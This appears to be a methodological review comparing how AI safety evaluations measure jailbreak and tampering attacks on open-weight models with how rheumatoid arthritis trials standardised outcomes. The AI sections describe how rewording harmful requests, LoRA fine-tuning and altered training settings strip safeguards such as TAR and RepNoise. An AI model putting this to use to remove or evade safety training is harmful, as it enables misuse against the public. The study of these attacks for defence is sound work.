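Shared lists make results easier to compare and save a lot of computation. In Chu and colleagues' study, GCG took an average of about 36 hours to attack one model with 160 requests. Researchers who later use a different subset have to rerun every earlier attack on it before they can compare results. Beyer and colleagues argue that cutting a list to save money can therefore cost the field more overall. They concede that small lists let academic teams test ideas quickly and are good enough to detect large effects. In tests of general knowledge, a carefully chosen set of 100 questions can closely approximate a model's score on more than 15,000.

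The case against fixed public lists is that they become dated, leak into training data and encourage tuning. Golchin and Wetter tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and found average baseline attack success rates of 3.86% on AdvBench and 10.55% on HarmBench. When they reworded the requests without the conspicuously alarming language, the models complied with most of them. The rewording may have changed some of the requests in other ways, but the size of the effect suggests that the originals now partly test whether a model recognises certain phrases.

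Leakage can happen even when researchers try to prevent it. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes a model trained on AdvBench, with JailbreakBench held out for testing. But 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests come from AdvBench, so the training and test sets probably overlap. In *SEMA*, the overlap is deliberate. The attacker was trained on a random 80% of AdvBench and tested on the other 20%, but most of the paper's tables cover the full list, to match earlier papers. About 416 of the 520 requests in those results were therefore in the training data. Using the full list makes the papers easier to compare in one respect, but an attack trained on most of the test requests has an advantage over one that was not.

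Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of HarmBench's requests for development and told researchers not to tune attacks or defences on the other 410, or on requests with the same meaning. A defence can follow this rule and still be tuned to one kind of attack. Lists of requests usually supply a standard opening for a compliant answer, and attacks such as GCG try to make the model produce it. Mazeika and colleagues trained their own defence, R2D2, against GCG. According to Beyer and colleagues, R2D2 holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for these openings but is still vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them much less. A test that included only attacks that aim for these openings would overstate how well R2D2 works.

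Beyer and colleagues propose a fixed public list with separate sections for training and testing, along with regular releases, perhaps every quarter, of new requests that developers have not seen. New requests would reduce leakage, but each release could be easier or harder than the last. Running some of the old requests alongside the new ones would help measure the difference in difficulty, as long as models had not learned to refuse the old ones.

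## Measuring tampering: from the TAR defence to TamperBench

A jailbreak changes only the prompt, whereas tampering changes the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of harmful answers. The attacker can then send the tampered model any request. Its ASR depends on the same four choices as a jailbreak's, and also on how much training the attacker did, how many training settings the attacker tried before keeping the best result, and how much of the model's general ability remained.

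At each step of fine-tuning, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples, often 16 to 64, and adjusts the weights slightly. The attacker chooses the number of steps, the size of the adjustments, and whether to train every weight or use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and takes less compute. Some combinations leave the safeguards in place and others ruin the model, so a defence that survives one attack may fail against a slightly different one.

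### Three outcomes

Harmful compliance after the attack is the closest equivalent of a jailbreak's ASR. Researchers send harmful requests to the tampered model and score the responses. Some report the share that succeeded, while Hossain and colleagues report the average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1. An average of 0.75 could mean that three quarters of the responses scored 1 and the rest were refusals, or that every response scored 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, the ASR would be 75% in the first case and 100% in the second.

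Some studies instead measure accuracy on hazardous knowledge, usually with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy, which is the target for a safeguard meant to remove hazardous knowledge from the model. Scoring requires no judge to decide what counts as harmful, but the measure is indirect because the questions test related expert knowledge rather than the dangerous knowledge itself.

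Developers of defences also often report how many training steps a safeguard withstood. That number depends on the definition of failure, such as WMDP accuracy rising above some threshold, and on when the test stopped. If a defence still holds at the end of a 1,000-step attack, we know only that it lasts at least 1,000 steps. Medical statisticians call such an observation censored and have standard methods for it, but those methods need the result of each run.

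### The dispute over TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a defence called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Its main purpose was to stop attackers from restoring hazardous knowledge that a developer had suppressed. TAR first scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks of up to 64 steps and adjusts the starting weights so that the attacks achieve as little as possible. The training minimises:

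$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\,L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\,\right] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\ L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights and attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack. *L*<sub>TR</sub> is low if the attacked model is still as unsure as possible about hazardous text, and *L*<sub>retain</sub> is low if the model still works normally on harmless text. The two *λ* values set how much each loss counts.

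Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B and tested it with 28 attacks, which ran for 1,000 steps by default and 5,000 in some cases. Without a defence, the model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. With TAR, it scored 24.0% before the attacks and an average of 31.3% after them, whereas with four other safeguards it recovered to between 57.2% and 60.1%. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.9%. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that TAR could resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but acknowledged that the two attacks using LoRA had broken it.

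*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested TAR on model weights released by TAR's developers. It repeated three of the original attacks, two of which had reportedly failed completely, five times each, with the training examples in a different random order each time. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, but the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the level of the undefended model.

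This is best-of-*K* success again, with training runs in place of prompts. The attacker needs only one success, because the changed weights persist and anyone can copy them.

Qi and colleagues found that two other small changes also made the attacks succeed more consistently: replacing the original training code with a widely used standard version, and changing how the size of the weight adjustments varied during training. They traced part of TAR's resistance to unstable training in the first few steps, which suggests that TAR had made the knowledge harder to recover without removing it.

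The format of the questions also mattered. An earlier release of the TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the usual format, but more than 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's chat format and read its full answers. Nobody had tampered with that model, so much of the knowledge was available to anyone who asked in the right format.

A later release fixed this problem but often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its accuracy on school maths was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues had described the loss of ability as modest, based on a general knowledge test where the model lost about 12 points. TAR improved the hazardous-knowledge outcome but raised the model's compliance with one set of harmful requests from 4.3% to 18.8%.

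Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the results varied and found two faults in their work. The text meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities contained a lot of hazardous material, which had caused the problem with the chat format. A software library had also overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks presented the examples in orders that TAR had already trained against. After they corrected the seeds, resistance was consistent for 500 steps and varied more after that.

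The revised version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* uses 26 attacks, averages three runs of each, and reports an average biosecurity accuracy of 35.2% after the attacks. The abstract of the conference version refers to "hundreds of steps" instead of thousands. The claimed resistance fell from 5,000 steps to 500, but the average rose by only four points because the revised average comes from a different suite with shorter attacks. A reviewer who compared only the averages would therefore miss most of the correction.

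Qi and colleagues found weaknesses similar to TAR's in RepNoise, a defence whose developers had tested it with the training examples always in the same order. When the examples were shuffled, the worst of five runs left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates used in the original tests.

### Steps, examples and cost

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap across the field. Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers test the defences, the best ones withstand only several hundred steps. Ordinary safety training fails within dozens of steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

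However, this comparison mixes steps with examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps use 9,600 examples, so both figures could describe the same defence. Hossain and colleagues, citing a 2025 version of the paper, give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look much larger. For TAR, the gap is real because the original 5,000 and the revised 500 are both counts of steps.

Casper and colleagues note that researchers also measure tampering in tokens, computation and effort, with no agreed standard. They doubt that the number of steps is a good measure of the obstacle an attacker faces, since thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it an open question whether obtaining suitable training data is harder than running the steps.

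Counting the steps in a successful run also leaves out failed runs. An attacker who tries 40 settings at up to 1,024 steps each could train for about 41,000 steps to find one that works. An attacker who already knew which settings had worked on a similar model would need fewer steps. To make results comparable, researchers would have to publish the number of steps, the batch size, the number of distinct examples, and the number of runs and settings they tried.

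### What TamperBench does

Few developers publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no sign in public documents that developers thoroughly test what their models can do with the safeguards removed.

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to give such tests a common protocol. They attacked 21 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences. Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Two use harmless text, to represent users who weaken the safeguards by accident. The remaining attack alters the model's internal activity without changing its weights.

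A search program tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack. It did not search settings for the attack on internal activity because each run took seven to eight times as much computation, so that attack's results may understate what an attacker could achieve.

Each trial *t* gives a StrongREJECT score *s<sub>t</sub>* and an accuracy *m<sub>t</sub>* on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten answer options per question that covers 14 subjects. If the model's accuracy before the attack was *m*<sub>0</sub>, the harmfulness reported for that pairing is:

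$$h = \max\left\{\, s_t \,:\, m_t \ge 0.9\, m_0 \,\right\}$$

Hossain and colleagues discard every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original accuracy, and report the most harmful of the rest. The 10% is relative, so a model that started at 59% accuracy can fall to 53.1%. Because *h* is the highest of up to 40 scores, chance will tend to raise it slightly.

A model's worst-case harmfulness is its highest *h* over all nine attacks. It was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a smaller test, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be safer.

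### Why cap the loss of ability?

Without the cap, the search can select a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost most of its knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and chose the most harmful version regardless of ability, its MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The StrongREJECT score didn't reflect this loss because wrong answers can still score highly.

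Relaxing the cap from 10% to 20% raised the harmfulness scores, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. Results under different caps are therefore not directly comparable, but a reviewer could apply a common cap if the researchers published both scores for every trial.

The cap has a weakness when the defence itself damages the model, because it compares the tampered model with the defended one. Two of the defences Hossain and colleagues implemented, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the MMLU-Pro accuracy of Llama 3 8B models from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing. This leaves hardly any ability for the cap to preserve, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

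TAR raises the same problem in a milder form. The published TAR model had a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was 18%, compared with about 45% without the defence. Some of that loss came from wrongly formatted answers, and accuracy was 24% under a more lenient grader. With a baseline of 18%, the cap allows a loss of only 1.8 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, so about ten answers could decide whether a trial counted. Studies therefore need to report accuracy for the undefended model and for the defended model before and after tampering.

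A single exam also can't measure every ability. When MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10%, scores on four other tests, covering maths, coding, conversation and following instructions, also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, were unrelated to changes on MMLU-Pro. A model could stay within the cap after losing the skills that matter for a biological request, or exceed it while keeping them. For other requests, such as writing harassing messages, general knowledge may hardly matter. Hossain and colleagues accept that not every successful attack has to preserve a model's abilities.

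### Swapping one measure for another

Hossain and colleagues measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT scores, and justify this by showing that other measures tend to move in the same direction. Across 48 pairings of model and attack, they calculated Spearman correlations, where 1 means that two measures rank the results identically and 0 means no relationship between the rankings. The change in StrongREJECT score had a correlation of 0.71 with the change on JailbreakBench, 0.66 with the change on SafetyGap and 0.54 with the change on Policy-Eval. SafetyGap covers help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and Policy-Eval scores responses against companies' usage policies.

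These correlations support the claim that tampering raises harmfulness on several measures, but they are too low for a reviewer to treat the measures as interchangeable. If the changes roughly follow a normal distribution, the chance that two measures agree on which of two results shows the larger change is:

$$\Pr(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

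Two metrics with a correlation *ρ* of 0.71 put a pair of defences in the same order about 76% of the time. For a *ρ* of 0.54 the figure is about 69%, and chance alone would give 50%. If one paper ranked two defences with StrongREJECT and another used Policy-Eval, the papers could therefore disagree on the order in nearly a third of comparisons. The correlations are uncertain because the 48 pairings come from only six models.

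Even a correlation of 1 would not make the scores equal, because one measure could give the same ranking with consistently lower numbers. Something like this happened when Hossain and colleagues kept the StrongREJECT requests but changed the judge from GPT-4o mini with the written scoring instructions to a small Gemma model fine-tuned to reproduce such scores. The table gives the average harmfulness after malicious attacks.

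| Model | GPT-4o mini | Fine-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with the CRL defence | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The Gemma judge's scores were 0.09 to 0.15 lower throughout. The CRL defence had no effect when GPT-4o mini was the judge, but it lowered harmfulness by 0.06 when Gemma was. Two papers that used different judges could therefore report scores that differ by 0.15 for the same defence.

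Measures of harmfulness and measures of ability are even less interchangeable. The correlation between changes in StrongREJECT score and changes in MMLU-Pro accuracy was −0.39. Changes in WMDP accuracy correlated with changes in the ability measures, as expected, since WMDP is also an exam. TAR's main result, on WMDP accuracy, and TamperBench's harmfulness scores therefore belong to different outcome domains, and a reviewer should not pool them.

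### Worst case or average?

Tamirisa and colleagues averaged their test results over all the attacks. Qi and colleagues object that 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, the most effective method, so it contributed little to the average.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 26 similar attacks leave a model's accuracy at 28% and two LoRA attacks restore it to 70%. The average is 31% if each attack has equal weight and 49% if each of the two methods does, while the worst case is 70%. Adding 20 more variants of the method that fails would lower the first average to just under 30%, although the model would be no safer.

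The worst case is the better outcome to measure if the question is whether someone determined to misuse a model could remove its safeguards, since the attacker can pick the method that works. But the worst case also depends on the test suite. Adding attacks or search trials can raise it but not lower it, so a defence will tend to look weaker in a more thorough study. Two worst cases are comparable only if the studies used the same attacks and the same amount of search.

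Hossain and colleagues report the average over malicious attacks alongside the worst case, partly to indicate how much an attacker might have to search. Qwen3 4B and its base version, which has not had further training, have worst-case scores of 0.85 and 0.89, but their averages are further apart, at 0.76 and 0.84. The further training may therefore make tampering somewhat less reliable without preventing it.

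An average also suits accidental tampering, where users don't choose the most damaging settings. The CRL defence lowered average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after fine-tuning on harmless text, but made no difference to the average after malicious attacks. A single average over both kinds of tampering would hide this difference.

A defence can also be useful against attackers with limited means. Hossain and colleagues tested a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Booster, a defence they tuned against this attack, reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model in the same experiment scored at least 0.82.

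Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which attackers a defence is meant to stop, and compare this to the certification of safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a specified set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers can use the rating to compare safes because the tools and time are the same, though it doesn't guarantee that nobody can open them. The equivalent for tampering would be to report a result for each attack at a stated budget, from which a reviewer could calculate the worst case or an average.

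### Safeguards that remove knowledge

TamperBench's main experiments test whether a model still refuses harmful requests after tampering. Refusal is the wrong outcome to measure for a safeguard that works by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. Once an attacker has trained such a model to comply, it may give detailed, confident and wrong answers. StrongREJECT could score these answers as highly harmful even if the safeguard had worked. Hossain and colleagues say their toolkit can also evaluate safeguards of this kind, but they did not include any in the study.

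Accuracy on hazardous knowledge is a better outcome here, although a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The TAR model scored 25% in one question format and 45% in another. Qi and colleagues also propose fine-tuning the model on data that does not contain the knowledge. If its accuracy recovers, the knowledge must still have been there. TAR failed this check, since training on text that it was supposed to remember largely restored its biosecurity score. With RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour.

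A more direct approach filters hazardous text out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025) as evidence that models trained this way can resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, which would be well beyond the several hundred they report for other defences. However, Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers, so the result still needs the kind of second-party test that changed the verdict on TAR.

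Filtering appears to work best for whole areas of science and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. Casper and colleagues also report that one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. But developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, so the difference is hard to explain.

In *Deep Ignorance*, a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a source containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. A closed-book test, which provides no such source, would show that the safeguard had worked but miss this remaining ability. Many models can now find sources themselves by searching the web, so a study of this kind of safeguard needs to report both closed-book and open-book scores, before and after tampering.

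## How rheumatoid arthritis trials came to measure the same outcomes

Different tampering studies report compliance scores, exam accuracy or training steps. In the 1980s, the outcomes measured in trials of rheumatoid arthritis treatments varied just as much. Rheumatoid arthritis makes the immune system attack the joints, causing pain, swelling and eventually permanent damage. No single test shows how ill a patient is, so researchers counted sore joints, tested grip strength, timed short walks, measured inflammation in the blood or took X-rays. A trial normally has one primary outcome, the result that matters most to its conclusion. Felson, Boers and Furst recall that arthritis trials often had 10 or 15, and that these differed from trial to trial.

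Measures with the same name could differ between trials. Tugwell and Boers (1993), in *OMERACT Conference on Outcome Measures in Rheumatoid Arthritis Clinical Trials: Introduction*, complained that research groups used their own variants of measures such as the "active joint count". Some measures duplicated each other, and some barely changed when patients got better. Most recorded inflammation, but a patient can have a normal blood test and still be unable to get dressed.

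North American and European researchers also favoured different outcomes, which made their trials very hard to combine. The rheumatologist Vibeke Strand told the magazine The Rheumatologist that, around 1990, regulators did not accept trials from other countries.

A trial that never measured pain can't contribute to a pooled estimate of pain relief. Trials in many fields besides arthritis have this kind of problem. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017), a guide to standardising trial outcomes, cites a study of 143 Cochrane reviews. In 102 of them, the reviewers could not obtain findings for key outcomes from the included trials. In 26, they lacked data on the review's primary outcome for more than half the patients. Another survey found that researchers had used 2,194 different scales in 10,000 schizophrenia trials.

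### From six meetings to one list

Rheumatologists held six meetings between 1980 and early 1992 on which outcomes trials should measure, and kept producing different lists. In Santa Barbara in 1980, they chose a joint score, pain and the patient's overall response. A year later in Hamilton, Canada, they included morning stiffness and grip strength. In Droitwich, England, in 1987, they left out both and chose a disability questionnaire, blood tests and X-rays.

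Tugwell and Boers then helped organise a conference in Maastricht in 1992, the first meeting of OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology). Participants filled in a questionnaire beforehand, heard the evidence on how well each measure worked, discussed it in groups and voted electronically. *OMERACT Conference on Outcome Measures in Rheumatoid Arthritis Clinical Trials: Conclusion* (1993) reports that they included clinicians, trial researchers, drug companies and regulators, and that they agreed on eight outcomes that every trial should measure at a minimum. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International League of Associations for Rheumatology (ILAR) ratified the set in 1994.

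| Outcome | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Tender joints | How many joints hurt when pressed or moved |
| Swollen joints | How many joints are swollen |
| Pain | The patient's rating of pain |
| Patient global assessment | The patient's overall rating of the disease |
| Physician global assessment | The doctor's overall rating of the disease |
| Physical disability | Difficulty with everyday tasks |
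| Acute phase reactants | Signs of inflammation in the blood |
| X-rays of the joints | Permanent damage, only in trials lasting at least a year |

A meeting in Boston in 1991 had already chosen the first six outcomes in the table, so the Maastricht conference added only the blood tests and the X-rays. Researchers could still measure anything else they liked.

### The ACR20 rule, with one patient

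After researchers agreed on what to measure, they still had to agree on how to decide whether a drug worked. If they test seven independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, a useless drug has a 30% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>7</sup>) of appearing to differ from placebo on at least one. The real chance is lower because these outcomes tend to move together, but it is still above 5%. Researchers also can't tell from an average whether every patient improved slightly or half improved a lot and the rest not at all.

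Some researchers therefore counted how many patients improved, but they disagreed on what improvement meant. In *American College of Rheumatology Preliminary Definition of Improvement in Rheumatoid Arthritis*, Felson, Anderson and colleagues (1995) looked at 15 trials published in 1992. Six of the trials defined improvement, each in a different way.

Felson and colleagues tested 40 candidate definitions of improvement. They sent rheumatologists the records of real trial patients, asked which patients had improved, and discarded the definitions that poorly matched the answers. They then applied the remaining definitions to five placebo-controlled trials, looking for those that best separated the drug from the placebo while counting few placebo patients as improved. They chose among the last eight based on ease of use and agreement with the rheumatologists. Four of the five trials had not measured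 disability, the kind of gap the core set was meant to prevent, so the researchers had to substitute grip strength.

The selected definition became known as the ACR20, after the American College of Rheumatology. A patient counts as improved if the tender and swollen joint counts both fall by at least 20% and at least three of the other five measures improve by at least 20%. The patient in this table is invented.

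| Measure | Before | After six months | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender joints | 20 | 14 | 30% |
| Swollen joints | 15 | 12 | 20% |
| Pain (0–100) | 60 | 45 | 25% |
| Patient global assessment (0–100) | 50 | 42 | 16% |
| Physician global assessment (0–100) | 60 | 40 | 33% |
| Disability (0–3) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 7% |
| C-reactive protein (mg/L) | 30 | 21 | 30% |

She counts as improved because both joint counts, pain, the physician's assessment and the blood test meet the threshold, although her own overall rating and her disability hardly changed. If she had had one more swollen joint after six months, her swollen joint count would have fallen by only 13% and she would have counted as a failure. A patient who improved by 90% on every measure would also count only as improved.

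The ACR20 gave trials a common result but lost this detail. *A proposed revision to the ACR20* (Felson, 2007) reports criticism that its threshold is low and that it detects change less well than continuous measures do. A committee set out to design a more sensitive measure from which researchers could still calculate the ACR20, so that new trials would remain comparable with old ones.

### Did researchers use the set?

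In *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years*, Kirkham, Boers and colleagues (2013) examined 350 trials from Cochrane reviews. They counted a trial only if it covered all seven outcomes, or all eight if it lasted at least a year. The table combines their figures for shorter and longer trials.

| Treatment | Full set, up to 1994 | Full set, from 1995 |
|---|---|---|
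| All drugs | 15 of 99 (15%) | 68 of 105 (65%) |
| Disease-modifying drugs | 12 of 45 (27%) | 26 of 37 (70%) |
| Biologics | no trials | 33 of 39 (85%) |
| Symptom-modifying drugs | 2 of 52 (4%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| All non-drug treatments | 3 of 81 (4%) | 13 of 65 (20%) |
| Rehabilitation | 0 of 55 | 1 of 40 (3%) |

Part of the overall rise came from biologics, a class of drugs that arrived after 1994, because most of their trials used the full set. But the share also more than doubled among trials of the older disease-modifying drugs. The average number of clinical outcomes per trial had stayed between six and seven since 1990, so researchers were not simply measuring more of everything.

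Later studies found still higher rates. *A methodological approach for assessing the uptake of core outcome sets* (Kirkham, Clarke and Williamson, 2017) examined drug trials in a public registry and found that 116 of the 143 completed or terminated trials with results (81%) had reported the full set. *Industry funding was associated with increased use of core outcome sets* (Kirkham, Bracken and colleagues, 2019) found that the rate had held at just over 80%. These samples differ from the 2013 sample, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

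The 81% also overstates how much data is available for pooling. It excludes 46 completed or terminated trials for which Kirkham and colleagues found no results. If those trials are included, a reviewer could find results covering the full set for 116 of 189 trials, or 61%. The researchers also counted any trial that used the ACR20 as having measured all seven outcomes, even if it did not report them separately. A reviewer interested in pain might therefore find only the percentage of patients who improved overall.

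### What regulators contributed

In 1988 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still recommending that trials measure grip strength, morning stiffness and the time taken to walk 50 feet. It released new guidance on rheumatoid arthritis in 1996, and European regulators adopted theirs in 1998. The organisations behind the core set had influenced both documents. The share of trials reporting the full set began to rise soon afterwards.

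The timing suggests that regulators helped, but it can't show how much. Use of the set had already started to rise before 1994, perhaps because researchers were converging on the same outcomes anyway. Comparing trials by funding source gives stronger evidence. In the 2019 study, 80% of industry-funded trials planned to measure the full set, compared with 60% of the others. Companies need regulators' approval to sell a drug, so they have more reason to follow the guidance. But industry-funded trials may also have more money for measurements, which would produce the same pattern.

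Awareness of the set also mattered. In the 2013 study, Kirkham and colleagues heard from 38 researchers who had run drug trials after the set came out. Of the 25 who had reported the full set, 24 had known about it when they designed their trial, while nine of the 13 who had not reported it in full had been unaware of it. One of the other four had measured every outcome in the set but forgotten to report one. Only half of the researchers contacted replied, and those who didn't may have been less interested in the set.

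### Other conditions

Rheumatoid arthritis is unusual in how widely its trials adopted a core outcome set. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, looked for studies measuring the uptake of 337 published core sets and found them for only 17. The share of trials that measured the full set was 12% for hip fracture, 20% for ankylosing spondylitis (a form of arthritis that mainly affects the spine) and zero in a study of gout. For psoriatic arthritis, it was 24% in trials from 2006 to 2010 and 59% in trials from 2010 to 2015.

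Use of a core outcome set can also decline. Smith, Mansfield and colleagues found that the share of trials measuring the full set for hip and knee osteoarthritis fell from 61% in 1997–2001 to 38% in 2012–2016. Of all these trials, 95% measured pain, but fewer than half included the patient's global assessment. Because full-set figures exclude trials that miss even one outcome, a reviewer could combine pain results from many more trials than those figures suggest.

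*Use of core outcome sets was low in clinical trials*, by Matvienko-Sikar, Avery and colleagues (2022), reports the lowest uptake. Of 95 trials in five leading medical journals, 93 did not report using a core set, and the other two used only part of one. But the researchers found a relevant set that predated the trial for only 31 of the 93. They made 39 comparisons between these 31 trials and the available sets, and in nine the trial covered every core outcome without mentioning the set.

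Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind the trials, and 31 replied. The most common obstacle, named by 68%, was that they preferred to choose their own outcomes. The studies in Hughes and colleagues' review suggested other reasons, including low awareness, a lack of validated measures, cost, and too little patient involvement in choosing the set.

More recent papers suggest the problem persists. *Core outcome sets and trials of nutrition and metabolism interventions* (2025) notes that only 13% of Cochrane reviews cite an existing core set. *Effects of Interprofessional Collaborative Practice in Older Adults’ Hip Fractures Care* (2026) found that the hip fracture set was used inconsistently, although 46% of the trials it reviewed were older than the set. Trials take years to plan, run and publish, so a new set can't affect the literature quickly.

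### The method that COMET generalised

The Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials (COMET) Initiative, launched in Liverpool in 2010, extended the approach to the rest of medicine. It keeps a public database of core sets, and its *Handbook* describes how to develop one.

Developers first decide which condition, patients and treatments the set will cover. A set for prostate cancer, for example, could cover all patients or only those whose cancer has not spread, and all treatments or only surgery.

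They then check whether a suitable set already exists or is being developed. In 2014 and 2015, a British and a Canadian researcher, unaware of each other, contacted COMET about developing a set for delirium. COMET put them in touch so they could work on one set together.

If a new set is needed, the developers first list every outcome that might belong in it. They collect outcomes from earlier trials and reviews, and interview patients to find ones that researchers have overlooked. The list can be very long, so they then have to agree on the few outcomes that every trial should measure.

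Many developers of core outcome sets now choose outcomes with a Delphi survey, in which people rate the outcomes anonymously over two or more rounds. They usually score each outcome from 1 to 9, where 7 to 9 means critical. Before the next round, they see their own scores and a summary of each group's scores, and they can change their ratings. The organisers set the threshold for agreement in advance. A common rule is to include an outcome if at least 70% of each group scores it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% score it 1 to 3.

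Suppose that 80% of patients but only 45% of doctors rate fatigue as critical in the first round. The doctors then see the patients' scores, and 72% of them rate it as critical in the second round. If the patients' scores hold steady and few people in either group give it a low score, fatigue goes into the set. If only 60% of the doctors had rated it as critical, the organisers would typically have taken it to a final meeting for discussion. Anonymity helps prevent senior doctors from dominating, but it doesn't guarantee real agreement, because some people may follow the majority and those who disagree may drop out between rounds.

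The developers choose instruments, the tools for measuring outcomes, only after agreeing on the outcomes. Williamson and colleagues explain that a fully specified outcome has four parts: the domain (such as anxiety), the instrument (the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale), the result recorded for each patient (the change in score after a stated time) and the way of combining patients' results (the share whose score fell by more than half). Two trials can match on the first three parts and still produce numbers that can't be pooled, because one reports an average change and the other a percentage of patients.

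### Minimum standards and the role of patients

Early developers of core outcome sets used very different methods. *Choosing Important Health Outcomes for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Gargon, Gurung and colleagues, 2014) found 198 sets, of which 15% were developed using a Delphi survey and 8% had no description of their method. In 2017, researchers connected with COMET published 11 minimum standards called COS-STAD (Core Outcome Set STAndards for Development).

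Four of the standards cover scope. Developers should state the condition, population and treatments the set applies to, and the setting in which people will use it. Three cover who takes part, which should include the researchers who will use the set, health professionals with experience of the condition, and patients or their representatives. The remaining four cover the process. The initial list of outcomes should reflect the views of both professionals and patients. Developers should fix the scoring method and the rules for adding or dropping outcomes in advance, and they should avoid ambiguous wording. The standards help a reader judge how much to trust a set, but they do not measure the quality of the set itself.

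Patients should help choose outcomes because they notice things that professionals miss. None helped choose the original arthritis outcomes. When patients first attended an OMERACT conference as delegates, in 2002, they identified fatigue as a major concern. OMERACT later recommended measuring it, but Kirkham and colleagues found in 2013 that only 4 of the 19 trials in their sample published since 2007 had done so. The main American and European rheumatology organisations had not added fatigue to the official set of outcomes.

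Professionals can also raise matters that patients avoid. Williamson and colleagues mention focus groups in which patients were reluctant to discuss sexual health, and recommend including both patients and professionals unless there is a good reason not to. Of the core outcome sets published by the end of 2014, 19% had included patients, compared with 88% of those in development in April 2016.

### Criticisms and replies

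A core set loses much of its value if researchers have several to choose from. Two groups produced overlapping but different sets for childhood asthma, one through an expert panel and the other through a Delphi survey of doctors and interviews with parents and children. COMET's database helps researchers avoid such duplication, but they may still face conflicting advice from regulators. In *Comparison of published core outcome sets with outcomes recommended in regulatory guidance* (2022), Saldanha, Dodd and colleagues matched 38 sets with guidance on the same conditions. For the typical set, 70% of the outcomes also appeared in the European guidance and 52% in the American guidance, at least in general terms. The shares fell to 46% and 26% when only exact matches counted. None of the 38 sets referred to the guidance.

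Critics also complain that developers often agree on outcomes without saying how to measure them. Of 227 outcome sets published by the end of 2014, 63% specified only what to measure. Two trials can then both report "pain" or "physical function" from questionnaires with different questions and scales. Williamson and colleagues reply that separating the two decisions reveals where no adequate instrument exists. That is useful to know, but reviewers still have results that are hard to combine. In CONCISE, a nutrition project, participants judged infection essential but could not agree on an instrument for it.

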